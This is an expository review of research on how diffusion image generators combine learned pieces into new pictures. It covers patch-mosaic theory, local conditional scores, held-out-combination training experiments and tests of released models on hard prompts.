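Kamb and Ganguli identify two biases that could do this in convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over the picture. One is locality, meaning that the score at a pixel depends only on the pixels in a square around it. The other is translation equivariance, meaning that shifting the noisy picture shifts the scores by the same amount, so the network treats a patch the same way wherever it lies. They then work out the best estimate of the score that any denoiser could make under these constraints. It has the same form as the exact score, but the weights depend on how closely the patch around each pixel matches patches from the training pictures, so different parts of one picture can move towards different training pictures.

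A two-pixel example shows the effect of locality. The training set is (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the noisy picture is (0.3, −0.1) at a signal fraction of 0.5. The exact score compares whole pictures. It gives (1, 1) a weight of 0.64, and both pixels end at 1. If the score at each pixel depends on that pixel alone, the weight on +1 is 0.70 for the first pixel but only 0.43 for the second. The first pixel then ends at 1 and the second at −1, which gives a picture that is not in the training set. Other starting noise would give (−1, 1). Two training pictures therefore give four possible outputs, and with a hundred independent pixels there would be $2^{100}$.

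Larger neighbourhoods restrict this freedom because they overlap. In an example from Kamb and Ganguli, the training set is one all-black and one all-white picture, and each neighbourhood is three by three pixels. The model can generate any black-and-white pattern in which every pixel has the majority colour of the square around it. This allows thick bands and blobs but no isolated dots. More generally, each pixel in a finished picture takes the value at the centre of the training patch that most resembles its surroundings. Kamb and Ganguli call the result a patch mosaic.

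Equivariance without locality would produce only shifted copies of whole training pictures, and locality without equivariance would reuse patches only in their original positions. With both, a patch from the corner of one training picture can appear in the middle of a new one. Real networks usually pad the edges of the picture with zeros, which lets them detect position near the edges, so patches at the edge match only other edge patches.

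### How well the mosaic theory fits

The theory predicts individual pictures, which makes it unusually easy to test. Kamb and Ganguli started the theoretical model and a trained network from the same noise and compared the two results pixel by pixel. They used small convolutional networks trained on handwritten digits, clothing, CIFAR-10 photographs and faces. They measured agreement with $r^2$, the share of the variation in pixel values that the prediction accounts for. The median $r^2$ was about 0.94 to 0.96 for the best-matched network on each dataset and around 0.9 for the other networks.

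The predictions depend partly on the trained networks, because the researchers measured the size of the neighbourhood in them. This size starts large and shrinks to a few pixels as the noise clears. But a short list of sizes cannot encode the thousands of images that the theory predicts, so the match between the predicted and generated images is strong evidence that these networks assemble patches.

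The theory also reproduces the networks' mistakes. The networks trained on clothing sometimes generated trousers with three legs and shirts with three sleeves, and the theoretical model did too when given the same noise. Late in generation, the neighbourhoods are less than about five pixels wide. Two areas further apart than that can each develop into a leg, because the calculation includes no check on the total number of legs.

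The theory is less accurate for networks with attention, which lets distant parts of a picture affect one another directly. On 100 pictures from a U-Net with attention, trained on CIFAR-10, the median $r^2$ fell to 0.77. That is still high, but the exact score, which can only produce training pictures, reached 0.48 on the same test. In the largest group of cases, the theory predicted a mosaic of patches arranged vaguely like an object, and the network produced a recognisable object in the same place against a smoother background.

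The debate over text-to-image models is about the missing part. A blurred arrangement of brown patches may match most of the pixel variation in a picture of a dog without looking like a dog. The denoisers in released text-to-image models use attention throughout, including to read the prompt, and Kamb and Ganguli say that a full theory of attention's role remains to be worked out. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (November 2026) extends the explanation to diffusion models that work on discrete symbols, but it too leaves attention-based networks to future work.

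The source of the locality is also uncertain. Lukoianov and colleagues argued in a 2025 paper that it emerges from the statistics of the data rather than from the design of the network. Two results fit this view. A U-Net's filters can together cover the whole picture, and the U-Nets that Bonnaire and colleagues trained eventually copied whole faces, which a score confined to small patches could hardly do. On faces, where eyes and mouths nearly always appear in the same places, Kamb and Ganguli's U-Net matched a version of the theory without equivariance better than the version with it. If networks learn locality from data, they may also learn other kinds of structure from it, such as how a scene separates into objects.

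### Adding the prompt

A patch mosaic has no place for a prompt, so it cannot explain why someone who asks for a cube on the left gets one there. Bradley (2025), in *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, extends the idea of locality to conditioning. Suppose the picture divides into separate regions $M_j$, and each condition $c_j$, such as "a cube here", controls only its own region, independently of the others. Then the distribution of pictures is a product:

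$$p(x \mid c_1, \dots, c_k) = p(x_{\text{rest}})\prod_{j=1}^{k} p(x_{M_j} \mid c_j)$$

Bradley calls a score local and conditional when its value at a pixel in region $M_j$ depends only on the pixels in that region and the condition $c_j$. The central theorem is that a distribution factorises in this way exactly when its scores are local and conditional for the same regions.

The proof starts by taking the logarithm of the density, which turns the product into a sum. The gradient at a pixel in the cube's region then keeps only the cube's term, because no other term contains that pixel. Noise is added to each pixel independently, so the regions stay independent and the result holds at every noise level. Conversely, if changing a pixel in the sphere's region never changes the score in the cube's region, then the second derivative of the log density across the two regions is zero. The log density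 is therefore a sum of one part for each region, and taking the exponential gives a product.

The theorem matters because its result does not depend on the number of objects. A network with these scores only needs to be able to draw one cube at each of nine places, and it can then draw nine cubes without having seen more than three together. This is compositional generalisation over places, although it looks like extrapolation in the number of objects. Real objects are not exactly independent, since they hide one another and cast shadows, but Bradley shows that a nearly independent distribution has nearly local scores, and that the approximation improves as noise increases. Early in generation, when noise is high, local scores could therefore determine the number and positions of objects, and shadows could be added later.

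Bradley tested this on CLEVR, computer-generated scenes of simple solids on a plain surface. Three models shared an architecture and a training set of 1.5 million pictures of one to three objects, and differed only in how they received the objects' locations. The table gives the largest number of objects each model could draw, and the results for versions whose architecture enforced locality.

| How the model receives locations | Standard network | Locality enforced |
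|---|---|---|
| Grid marking every object | 7 | not tested |
| Grid marking one object at random | 2 | 9 |
| List of coordinates for every object | 3 | 9 |

Measurements inside the networks agreed with the theorem. In the model that reached seven objects, the score near each marked location responded to that location's marker and hardly at all to the others, particularly at high noise. The other two standard models lacked this pattern. The single-marker model's failure was expected, because its training never included a condition with two locations. The coordinate-list model reached only three objects, even though the list contains much the same information as the full grid, so the format alone made the difference.

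Bradley enforced locality by having the network denoise overlapping patches 40 pixels wide, in pictures 128 pixels wide, and giving it only the locations inside each patch. When the patches covered the whole picture, the single-marker model failed again. This is better evidence than a correlation, because changing only the locality changed the outcome. A version trained on pictures of one object could draw five objects.

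These results somewhat overstate the models' ability. A model counted as reaching nine if it drew nine objects at least half the time and at least seven objects 90% of the time, and passed the same test for every smaller number. When Bradley asked the single-marker model with enforced locality for nine, an automatic classifier counted exactly nine in 351 of 1,024 pictures and ten in another 317. The coordinate-list model with enforced locality often put objects in the wrong places. More importantly, Bradley knew that the conditions were locations and built the patches accordingly, whereas the words in an ordinary prompt are not already attached to regions of the image.

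The evidence from a released model is mixed. Bradley tested SDXL, a 2023 successor to Stable Diffusion, with a prompt for a horse with a dog to its left and a cat to its right. The score at a point depended mainly on nearby pixels, especially at low noise, as Kamb and Ganguli would expect. But each word influenced all parts of the image almost equally, whereas if the conditional score were local, "dog" would matter mostly on the left. SDXL rarely put all three animals in the right places.

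A word like "watercolour" affects every pixel, so dividing the picture into regions can't isolate its effect. The theorem still applies if the concepts are separated in the network's internal features rather than in the pixels. In that case, two independent concepts should change the features in directions at right angles to each other, with a cosine similarity of zero. In SDXL, the similarity was 0.27 to 0.33 between concepts from different categories, such as an animal and an art style, and 0.41 to 0.47 within a category. The within-category figures are 1.4 to 1.6 times the others, but the same ratio in the output pixels is already 1.42. Bradley takes these results as quantitative evidence of separation in the features. However, the separation is only partial, and a network could pass this test without having the full structure.

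SDXL's training set is undisclosed, so Bradley also examined a model trained on a known collection of Flickr photographs. Its features were about as well separated as SDXL's, and it drew a cow jumping over a candlestick, a combination absent from the collection.

### Combinations with few training examples nearby

Bradley's theorem describes what the correct score looks like, but a network still has to learn it, and it learns from wherever the training pictures are. Soiffer, Squires and colleagues (2026), in *Catastrophic Compositional Generation*, argue that this often defeats plain conditional diffusion models. They consider a model that has learned a base distribution $P_0$, such as empty rooms, and two variations on it, such as rooms with a couch ($P_1$) and rooms with a painting ($P_2$). If the two additions are independent, the distribution of rooms with both is

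$$P^*(x) \propto \frac{P_1(x)\,P_2(x)}{P_0(x)}$$

and its score is $s_1 + s_2 - s_0$. In principle, then, the model could generate rooms with both after learning only the three simpler distributions. The distance $d$ between what it actually generates, $\tilde P$, and the correct distribution has two parts:

$$d(\tilde P, P^*) \;\le\; d(\tilde P, P^*_\theta) + d(P^*_\theta, P^*)$$

where $P^*_\theta$ is the combination of the distributions as the network has learned them. The first part is the inference-time approximation error. It arises because adding the scores together is correct for clean pictures but generally wrong at intermediate noise levels. The second is the score estimation error, which comes from inaccuracies in the learned scores themselves. When each condition controls a separate region, as in Bradley's theorem, the approximation error disappears and only the estimation error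 remains.

The simplest example replaces the picture with two numbers, each with a variance of 1 in the base distribution. One condition raises the variance of the first number to 10, the other does the same for the second, and the combination should have a variance of 10 in both. About 12% of samples from the combination have both numbers more than 3 away from zero, compared with about one in a thousand under either condition alone. The network therefore has to work in a region where it has hardly any training examples.

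Subtraction makes this worse. Where the second number is 3, its scores are −3 under the first condition, −0.3 under the second and −3 in the base distribution. The correct total is $-3 - 0.3 + 3 = -0.3$, so a 10% error in either of the large terms is as large as the total itself.

Soiffer and colleagues measured the distance between generated and correct samples, where lower is better. Exact formulas for the scores gave 0.11, and a network trained on 10,000 examples gave 0.39. When they changed the base distribution so that the combination fell where training examples were plentiful, the network's distance was 0.07. They also tried Feynman–Kac correction, a technique for cancelling approximation error that follows many samples at once and repeatedly keeps those with the highest computed weights. With 256 samples, it raised the network's distance from 0.39 to 2.82, because there was no approximation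 error to cancel in this case and the technique selected samples according to the network's mistakes.

A test with pictures of rooms gave a similar result. Rooms with both objects in a pair made up under 2% of the training pictures for each condition, so the combinations were rare but not unseen. The generated pictures sometimes included both a couch and a painting, which occupy different parts of the picture. In the samples shown, they never included both a couch and a coffee table, which need the same floor space, and the pictures were badly warped. These samples are weaker evidence than the numerical experiments because they are only illustrative and come with no success rates.

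Soiffer and colleagues conjecture from this that in some well-motivated settings, no sampling technique can efficiently generate the missing combination from a "vanilla" model, meaning a network trained with the usual objective and no design feature meant to help with combinations. They suggest models that work on learned representations as one remedy, which includes models that use compressed grids, like Stable Diffusion. Their method also adds up the scores for separate conditions outside the model, whereas a text-to-image model receives the whole prompt at once and has learned from captions that already combine many things. The result is a reason to expect released models to have trouble with rare combinations, but it doesn't establish how much.

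*Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), published a month earlier, seems to show the opposite. Its method recovers unseen combinations from the density that a trained model has already learned, starting from one example picture of the unseen combination. It adds noise to the example at several levels and follows the score uphill to nearby peaks of the density. Each peak looks like a clean picture and captures some of what the example contains, such as the right digit or the right background. The method picks the peaks that best account for different parts of the example, multiplies the bell curves around them into a single distribution, and steers generation with the score of that distribution.

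The first test used coloured digits on coloured backgrounds, with 120 of the 160 possible combinations in training and 40 left out. The researchers compared the generated pictures with other real pictures of the same combination, using F1, a score that combines realism and variety. Their method scored 63%, and 76% after brief further training on its own output. Sampling from the most similar trained combinations scored only 5% to 7%, mainly because the digit was wrong.

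Photographs of faces were much harder. The researchers left out 23 of 74 combinations of attributes like hair colour, beard and smile. The method's F1 was 16%, compared with 20% for sampling close to the example picture. The additional training raised the method's F1 to 25%. The generated faces were realistic and showed the right attributes, but they covered only 9% of the real variety.

These results count against a strong reading of the conjecture, since an ordinary trained model evidently contains usable information about some combinations it was never trained on. They do not refute it, because the two methods start with different information. Wang and colleagues' method starts with a picture of the target, which already shows where the combination lies in the space of pictures. In Soiffer and colleagues' experiments, the model has to find that place from a description alone, and it fails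 at this step. The coloured digits are also a mild test, because three quarters of the combinations were in the training data. Measuring how much success depends on which combinations are missing would require experiments that deliberately vary them.

### Recombination and generality

The theories largely support the claim that image generators recombine what they were trained on. People who regard the generators as narrow often cite this, but it is weak evidence of narrowness, because every sentence in a novel also recombines known words and that doesn't make the novelist narrow. How narrow a generator is depends more on what pieces it recombines and what determines how they fit together.

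The narrow reading has good support when the pieces are patches of pixels. In Kamb and Ganguli's convolutional networks, almost the only constraint on a picture is that neighbouring patches must be consistent, so the networks can generate trousers with three legs. They generate an enormous number of new pictures but show no sign of representing what the pictures depict. However, this finding applies to small networks without attention or prompts, and the patch theory fits less well when networks have attention.

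It is harder to argue that diffusion models learn only narrow image statistics if the pieces they recombine are larger. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (Favero, 2025) analysed artificial data in which small features combine into larger ones according to a grammar, much as strokes make letters and letters make words. Diffusion models can learn to build new examples of this data level by level, and the number of training examples they need grows as a power of the data's dimension rather than exponentially. Favero also predicted that such a hierarchy would produce an abrupt change at a certain point in generation, and found one in real images and text. A model that has learned such a hierarchy has learned something about how its data is organised, even though it still only recombines pieces. So far, the only evidence that released text-to-image models have separate features for objects and styles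 is the partial separation in SDXL and the Flickr model.

A better argument for narrowness is that recombination requires ingredients the model already has. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes familiar ingredients in unfamiliar combinations, and that no full mechanism yet exists for detecting, keeping and reusing new ones. Their method sometimes produced ingredients that looked new, but only by interpolating between known ones. Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. By that definition, needing the ingredients in advance is a more serious limitation than relying on recombination. A model that could draw every possible arrangement of the things in its training pictures would still need more training to draw something that none of those pictures contained.

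## Training experiments with held-out combinations

Researchers cannot use released models to test how well image generators cope with missing combinations, because nobody outside the companies can check which combinations were missing. Many developers keep their training pictures secret. Even a public collection is hard to search, since a caption like "birthday party" leaves out the red cone on somebody's head. For *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026) measured how often captions in LAION-2B, a public set of about two billion web images, give a number of objects. They needed a language model to separate phrases like "two dogs" from prices, dates and measurements, and they sampled only 5% of the captions that contained number words. They obtained a frequency for each number, but they could not tell from these frequencies whether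 any picture showed, say, seven purple spheres.

Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* that a high score on a test of prompts may therefore reflect pictures the model saw in training. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a new model from scratch on pictures drawn by a program, because they can then choose which combinations to include. The models have to be small and the pictures simple, but a correct picture of a withheld combination cannot be a copy of a training picture.

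### The order in which combinations appear

*Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment of this kind. Each picture showed a single circle or triangle, which was red or blue and large or small. The 5,000 training pictures covered four of the eight possible combinations: the large red circle and the three that differ from it in one property. Three of the missing combinations differed from a training combination in only one property. The fourth, the small blue triangle, differed from every training combination in at least two. The network received three numbers instead of a text prompt, so a text encoder could not have caused any failure.

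The model eventually drew all the missing combinations. Shapes and sizes were roughly right by the fourth pass through the training set, but almost everything came out red, the most common colour in training, until about the tenth. Around the twentieth pass, the model began to use blue for combinations one change away from those it had trained on. Small blue triangles appeared quite suddenly around the fortieth pass.

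Okawa and colleagues explain the suddenness by the fact that a combination needs all its ingredients at once. If a network has a probability $p$ of acquiring each ability in a given step of training, and never loses one, then after $t$ steps it has all $n$ abilities with probability

$$P(n) = \left(1-(1-p)^t\right)^n$$

With $p = 0.05$, the network has a given ability with probability 0.40 after ten steps and 0.87 after forty. The probability that it has all of three given abilities rises from 0.06 to 0.66 over the same interval. Okawa and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why large generative models sometimes seem to acquire new abilities abruptly.

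How sudden the jump looks depends a good deal on the scoring. The researchers multiplied the scores for shape, colour and size, and a product of three rising numbers stays low for longer than their sum, then climbs more steeply. When they added the scores instead, progress looked smooth. Colour also lagged far behind the other two properties, so much of the late jump came from the model learning to use blue. The more robust result is that the model learned combinations closer to the training set first. This also held when the researchers added background colour as a fourth property, and partly held for photographs of faces, where the model learned one unseen combination before some that were in the training set.

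Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) proposed in a follow-up, *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, that a network becomes able to produce a combination when its learning takes a sudden turn, even if an ordinary prompt does not yet elicit it. They tested this by directly altering the network's internal values and its inputs. If they are right, a network that draws the wrong picture may still be able to draw the right one.

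Success also depended on which four combinations went into training. In another version of the experiment, the training set still included every shape, colour and size, but the only small objects were blue triangles. When the researchers requested small circles, the model drew small triangles, because nothing in its training separated being small from being a triangle. Further training on large blue triangles did not help, and training on the missing small circles made the model lose some of what it had learned before.

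### Continuous and discrete predictions

The experiment with eight shapes does not show whether diffusion contributed to the success. Farid, Sahay and colleagues (2025) reused the shapes in *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* to compare MaskGIT with a diffusion transformer, a diffusion model whose denoiser consists largely of attention layers. MaskGIT is a different type of image generator that describes each patch of a picture by the number of an entry in a fixed codebook. The network trains on pictures with some of these numbers hidden and learns to assign a high probability to the correct ones.

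Both models did well on the combinations they were trained on, but only the diffusion transformer did well on the held-out ones. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which an automatic classifier found the right shape, colour and size.

| | In training | One change away | Two changes away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion transformer | 97.3 | 99.0 | 96.9 |
| MaskGIT | 85.6 | 52.4 | 0.7 |

A model that guessed each property at random would score 12.5%. MaskGIT scored only 0.7%, so it was systematically drawing something other than a small blue triangle.

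The two models differ in several ways, and Farid and colleagues changed these more or less one at a time. They first gave the diffusion transformer a codebook-type compression network. The model learned more abruptly but composed about as well in the end, so the compression network did not cause the gap between the two models. Next they tried MAR, which hides parts of the picture as MaskGIT does but fills each one in by diffusion. It also composed well, so hiding was not the cause either. The third model, GIVT, does not use diffusion. It resembles MaskGIT but predicts a blend of bell curves over continuous values instead of a codebook number. Going from MaskGIT to GIVT produced most of the improvement, and going from GIVT to MAR added much less.

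MaskGIT therefore seems to do worse because it predicts discrete symbols, while the other three models predict continuous quantities. The same gap appeared between two models that generate a picture one patch at a time. On combinations two changes away, the continuous version scored 46.9% and the discrete one 6.2%. Changing the learning rate, network depth, batch size or training length did not fix MaskGIT's poor results.

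One possible reason is that codebook numbers have no meaningful order. If the correct entry is 212, the loss penalises a nearly identical entry as much as a completely different one, whereas a continuous loss falls as the prediction gets closer. Farid and colleagues suspect that a continuous loss makes it easier for a network to represent shape and colour separately, but they call this speculation. Some indirect evidence comes from a version of MaskGIT that they also trained to predict its own continuous internal values for hidden parts of the picture. This modified model composed better, though not as well as the diffusion transformer. When they switched off the neurons most involved in colour, its accuracy fell by 38 percentage points on combinations that varied in colour but by only 5 on those that varied in shape. In the ordinary MaskGIT the drops were 18 and 15 points, so its colour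 neurons mattered almost as much for shape as for colour.

The advantage of diffusion is smaller on real photographs. The researchers generated 100 faces with a withheld combination of gender, hair colour and smile, and checked whether the most similar real photograph had the same combination. The combinations matched for 27% of the diffusion transformer's faces and 21% of MaskGIT's, where chance is 12.5%. The gap was wider on driving videos, where the diffusion version scored 47% and 43% on two withheld combinations of time of day and turning direction, and the MaskGIT version scored 18% and 14%.

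These results are some evidence against the view that a network trained with a loss computed on image values can learn only superficial statistics. In this comparison, the models with such a loss were the ones that separated the properties of objects well enough to recombine them. The claim about discrete symbols is less certain because the evidence for it comes mainly from small models and a few simple properties.

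### The effect of incomplete labels

The diffusion transformer achieved its near-perfect scores with unusually good labels, which gave the exact hue and size of every object. A caption might say only "a red circle" or "a circle". Farid and colleagues imitated both the imprecision and the omissions of captions. When they replaced exact values with two categories, composition became less reliable. When they kept the exact values but deleted each one with a probability of 10%, the network failed on several of the unseen combinations. Composition was worst when they did both. A typical mistake was to draw a large red triangle, which was in the training set, when asked for a large blue one.

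They also replaced the numbers with sentences encoded by CLIP, the text encoder in the original Stable Diffusion. The diffusion transformer's accuracy on small blue triangles fell from 96.9% to 48.4%. Its accuracy on the training combinations also fell, from 97.3% to 74.2%, so part of the drop was not specific to new combinations. When some training sentences also omitted a property, accuracy on small blue triangles fell further, to 1.6%. Accuracy on the training combinations barely changed, so this further drop was specific to new combinations.

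When a label leaves out a property, the network must infer it from the pictures alone, and a training set with four kinds of object provides little evidence. Web captions omit far more than one property in ten, so this experiment gives a reason to expect similar problems in released models. But those models also train on much more varied pictures, and Farid and colleagues note that large, diverse data can help a network identify unlabelled properties.

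### Scenes with several objects

All of these pictures of shapes contained a single object. Jeong and colleagues built a set of computer-generated scenes called MOSAIC to study scenes with more than one. It has three tasks, each with a ten-by-ten grid of combinations:

- Attribution: a sphere in one of ten colours next to a cube in one of ten colours.
- Counting: one to ten spheres, all in the same one of ten colours.
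- Spatial relations: a sphere in one of ten colours, at one of ten angles from a brown sphere.

The researchers withheld combinations by removing 0, 1, 3, 5 or 8 diagonals from the grid. Each diagonal wraps around at the edge and has one cell in every row and column, so removing it removes exactly one pairing for each colour, count or angle. With eight diagonals removed, every colour and angle still appeared in the training set, but each colour appeared at only two of the ten angles. The researchers added pictures to the remaining cells to keep the training set about the same size.

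Accuracy on the withheld combinations fell as the researchers removed more diagonals. This happened in all three tasks, with training sets of 10,000, 50,000 and 100,000 pictures, and in both network designs. Attribution and spatial relations stayed accurate throughout on the combinations that remained in training. More pictures improved accuracy on the withheld combinations, but neither more pictures nor longer training prevented the collapse.

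The model handled attribution best, counting less well, and spatial relations worst. With half the grid held out, it tended to replace purple with red or blue, and to draw one sphere too many or too few. These errors were usually close to the right answer, which suggests the model had learned something about colours and numbers. Its wrong angles, by contrast, were scattered around the circle with no clear pattern.

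Confining the objects to fixed sectors of the scene left overall accuracy on unseen combinations about the same, because counts and angles became somewhat more accurate but colours became less accurate. In a further test, the researchers used ten kinds of everyday object, including laptops, dogs and couches, and withheld certain pairs from training. When prompted for a withheld pair, the model often drew only one of the two objects.

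The model struggled to count even when no combination was held out. With 2,000 training pictures, it counted almost perfectly because it had memorised them. With 10,000, it could not memorise them all and had not yet learned to count. At its best, it drew one sphere correctly every time and ten spheres 44% of the time. Further training made it draw too few spheres, although its pictures stayed sharp and its training loss kept falling. With 100,000 pictures, most of the problem disappeared.

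The evidence from Jeong and colleagues supports the conclusion that a network of about 90 million parameters does not acquire a mechanism for composing several objects from 100,000 pictures when much of the grid of combinations is missing. This is narrower than their own conclusion that diffusion models lack such a mechanism. Bradley's CLEVR experiments, in which a network with enforced locality generalized from three objects to nine, suggest that network design can make a large difference.

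### Values outside the training range

Sethi and colleagues tested both new combinations and new values with a set of programs they call the Visual Generative Lab. Most of their models had about 22 million parameters and worked directly on 64×64-pixel images. To test size, for example, they trained a model on circles with every whole-number radius from 5 to 20 pixels, then requested radii between those values, such as 12.5, and outside the range. All the models were perfect on the values in their training sets.

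| | Training range | Tested outside the range | New values inside | Values outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | radius 5 to 20 pixels | 1 to 4 and 21 to 30 pixels | 96.8% | 51.5% |
| Position | up to 18 pixels from the centre, across and down | about 5 or 6 pixels beyond the edge of the range | 97.4% | 29.7% |
| Rotation | 45° to 315° | all other whole degrees | 100% | 68.0% |
| Count | 2 to 7 circles | 0, 1, 8 and 9 circles | none to test | 52.5% |

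The 51.5% for size combines reliable success up to a radius of 24 with failure at 27 and above, where the circles began to look square. If the researchers had tested radii only up to 24, the score would have been much higher. Accuracy for position also depended on how far the test went beyond the training range, falling from 49% at just under five pixels to 11% about a pixel further out. The model tended to place distant circles too close to the positions in its training data.

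So the models can go only a little beyond their training data. They do better than a model that always drew the nearest training value, which would score 7.1% on size and zero on position and count. But they did not learn the simple rule that the requested number is the radius, even though the training set included sixteen evenly spaced radii. This supports the view that image generators learn narrow image statistics more than the results on new combinations do.

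In the rotation experiment, accuracy outside the training range depended on the random seed. Sethi and colleagues trained ten copies of the model on the same pictures of arrows, changing only the seed, which sets the network's starting weights, among other things. All ten were accurate to about half a degree inside the training range. Outside it, four copies had an average error below 2°, three had errors of 8° to 15°, and three had errors above 40° and produced X-shaped blobs instead of arrows near 0°. The copies had evidently learned different things from the same pictures, so someone who tested only one could have concluded either that diffusion models understand rotation or that they do not.

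Rotation arguably tests interpolation rather than extrapolation. The network received each angle as a sine and a cosine, which puts 359° close to 0°, so the missing angles form a 90° gap with training examples on both sides. That may be why some copies of the network succeeded on every missing angle, while none succeeded on every missing size or position.

The three copies also differed widely in counting, which the average doesn't show. One failed on every new number except zero, for which it correctly left the picture empty. Another usually got one, eight and nine right but drew one to three circles when the researchers asked for none.

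Increasing the training set from 10,000 to 80,000 pictures did not improve accuracy outside the range for any of the four properties. A larger network, with about 306 million parameters, was better on average at position and count but not at size or rotation. The way the network received the number mattered more than the amount of data or the size of the network. For size, a simple linear layer gave the 51.5% in the table, while a wave-based encoding that transformers commonly use for positions gave 7.1%.

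### Variety of combinations and number of pictures

Sethi and colleagues tested separately how the number of pictures and the number of different combinations in the training data affect accuracy on new combinations. The two numbers usually increase together as a dataset grows. They used four shapes and eight colours, which make 32 combinations, and trained models on 8, 16 or 24 of them. They kept the total number of pictures fixed, so training on more combinations meant fewer examples of each. With about 15,000 pictures, accuracy on the withheld combinations was 38% after training on 8 combinations, 90% after 16 and 100% after 24. Adding more pictures of the same combinations did not consistently improve accuracy.

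The number of colours each shape appeared in during training seems to matter most. When the model had seen each shape in two colours on average, it drew about 40% of the new combinations correctly. With four colours per shape, the figure was between 59% and 100%, depending on how many shapes and colours there were. With six or more, it was always 100%. The researchers also trained a network on each of five random choices of 16 combinations. Four of the networks scored 100% and one scored 87.5%, so the choice made little difference. It mattered far more in the experiment with small blue triangles, where each property had only two values and an unlucky choice could make two properties perfectly correlated.

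Most other pairs of properties behaved like colour and shape. For position and size, accuracy on size rose from 46% to nearly 100% as the share of combinations in training grew from a quarter to three quarters. The exception was shape and count, where accuracy did not improve on either property. In most of the shape and count pictures, the objects touched and merged, so the scoring program could not recognise their shapes.

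The coverage result fits the idea that a network learns to treat colour and shape as separate only after seeing them vary separately. It can then draw the missing pairs without having seen examples of them, which retrieval cannot fully explain. But the network has to see a triangle in about six colours before it can draw one in any colour, which is unimpressive by Chollet's standard of learning efficiency.

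The separation between attributes is also incomplete. Sethi and colleagues trained a model on size, position, shape and colour together, and it drew every new combination correctly as long as each value was inside its training range. When they requested a position just outside the range, the model put the object in the wrong place and its accuracy on shape also fell to 32%, while accuracy on colour stayed at 100%. A model that represented position separately from shape would have drawn the right shape in the wrong place. An unfamiliar size did not cause a similar drop in accuracy on position, shape or colour.

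### Why the results differ

With half of all combinations withheld from training, the diffusion models trained by Okawa and colleagues and by Farid and colleagues drew the missing combinations almost perfectly, while those trained by Jeong and colleagues did badly. The proportion withheld matters within each experiment, but it cannot explain this difference.

Jeong and colleagues point out that the earlier experiments used single objects and continuous properties. Only two colours were named, but the shade varied from picture to picture, so the training set contained many slightly different combinations. MOSAIC's labels are separate categories, and the label for "seven" doesn't indicate that it lies between six and eight. The rounding experiment by Farid and colleagues supports this explanation, since composition became less reliable when they replaced exact values with categories.

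Labels cannot be the whole explanation, because Sethi and colleagues also gave their models colour and shape as plain categories and still got perfect results after training on three quarters of the combinations. Those pictures contained one object. When the researchers paired colour with count, a model trained on half the combinations drew the right number of objects in only 38% of the new combinations. Training on three quarters raised this to 97%. Scenes with several objects seem to require training on a larger share of the combinations, at least in small models.

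Bradley's theorem suggests why spatial relations are the hardest. Conditions combine easily when each controls its own region of the picture. A cube's colour, for example, affects only the area the cube occupies. An instruction to put a red sphere at a certain angle from a brown one has no fixed region, because the red sphere's correct position depends on where the brown one ends up. Nobody has tested this explanation on MOSAIC, but it fits the order of difficulty.

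Results for text encoders also seem to conflict. Sentences encoded with CLIP made composition worse for Farid and colleagues, and for Sethi and colleagues they cut accuracy on new sizes inside the training range from 96.8% to 13.3%. Jeong and colleagues found a small improvement. The sentences probably hurt in the first two cases because they replaced exact numbers, whose order let the network place 12.5 between 12 and 13. In the third, MOSAIC, they replaced categories with no order, so the switch probably lost less information.

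### From small models to large ones

A success in these experiments is stronger evidence about large models than a failure is. If a small diffusion model can draw a combination that was certainly absent from its training set, diffusion training does not limit a network to retrieving familiar pictures, and there is no obvious reason why a larger network would lose the ability. A failure may only be due to a small network, a narrow training set or a poor way of feeding in the labels. Okawa and colleagues compare their models to the fruit flies and mice used in biology, which help researchers form hypotheses but do not settle what happens in humans.

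Some of the failures persist in more realistic conditions. When Sethi and colleagues used textured scenes, position and count were about as hard to extrapolate as before, and size was harder. Accuracy on rotation rose by about 20 percentage points, but that is within the variation between copies of the model. The researchers also prompted eight released models for red circles and arrows with a given count, position, size or direction. None followed the requested size, and the highest accuracy on count was 58%. The newest model, FLUX.2 klein, was right 89% of the time on position and 74% on direction, far ahead of older models such as Stable Diffusion 1.5. The researchers do not know what data these models were trained on, so the improvement could come from better generalisation or from training data that covered more of these cases.

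The largest difference between the experiments and a released model is the number of concepts. MOSAIC pairs each colour with at most ten counts or angles, while a web-scale collection contains thousands of kinds of red things. If about six partners are enough for a colour and a shape, then common adjectives and nouns in a released model have far more than enough, which would explain why such models can draw blue lizards and avocado chairs. Relations are less well covered. Jeong and colleagues found that "in front of" appears in LAION-2B captions more than ten times as often as "left of" or "right of".

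None of these experiments can show whether a network that has already learned thousands of concepts needs fewer examples to learn the next one, because their networks start from random weights. Needing fewer examples would be a sign of general ability in Chollet's sense. The nearest evidence comes from further training of Stable Diffusion 3, a large released model, on about 1,500 captioned pictures of spatial relations and counts. Jeong and colleagues found that the model steadily improved at spatial relations but got worse at counting, even on prompts from the training set.

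## Tests of released image models on difficult prompts

Released image models can now draw many of the scenes that models failed to draw in 2022, but they still fail most prompts that require reasoning about what to draw. Tests of these models lack the controls of the training experiments, but they cover the large networks that people argue about and scenes far more varied than coloured cubes. The results have become harder to interpret as the systems have improved, because the best ones now seem to include a language model that may do part of the reasoning.

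### Early failures and retests

Marcus's *Horse rides astronaut* (2022) reports that all four pictures Google's Imagen made of a horse riding an astronaut were wrong. Commentators suggested that Imagen had learned that horses do not ride people, or that it lacked suitable training pictures. Then Behnam Neyshabur, a scientist at Google, got the right picture from Imagen by rewording the request. Marcus concluded that the model could draw the scene and that the weakness lay in the connection between language and images. He also suspected that it had succeeded with an astronaut riding a horse through something closer to matching keywords than to parsing a sentence. He had no access to Imagen and relied on examples others had published. *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2* (Marcus, Davis and Aaronson, 2022) tested that model on fourteen deliberately hard prompts, with ten pictures for each.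 For five of the prompts, at least one picture was fully correct.

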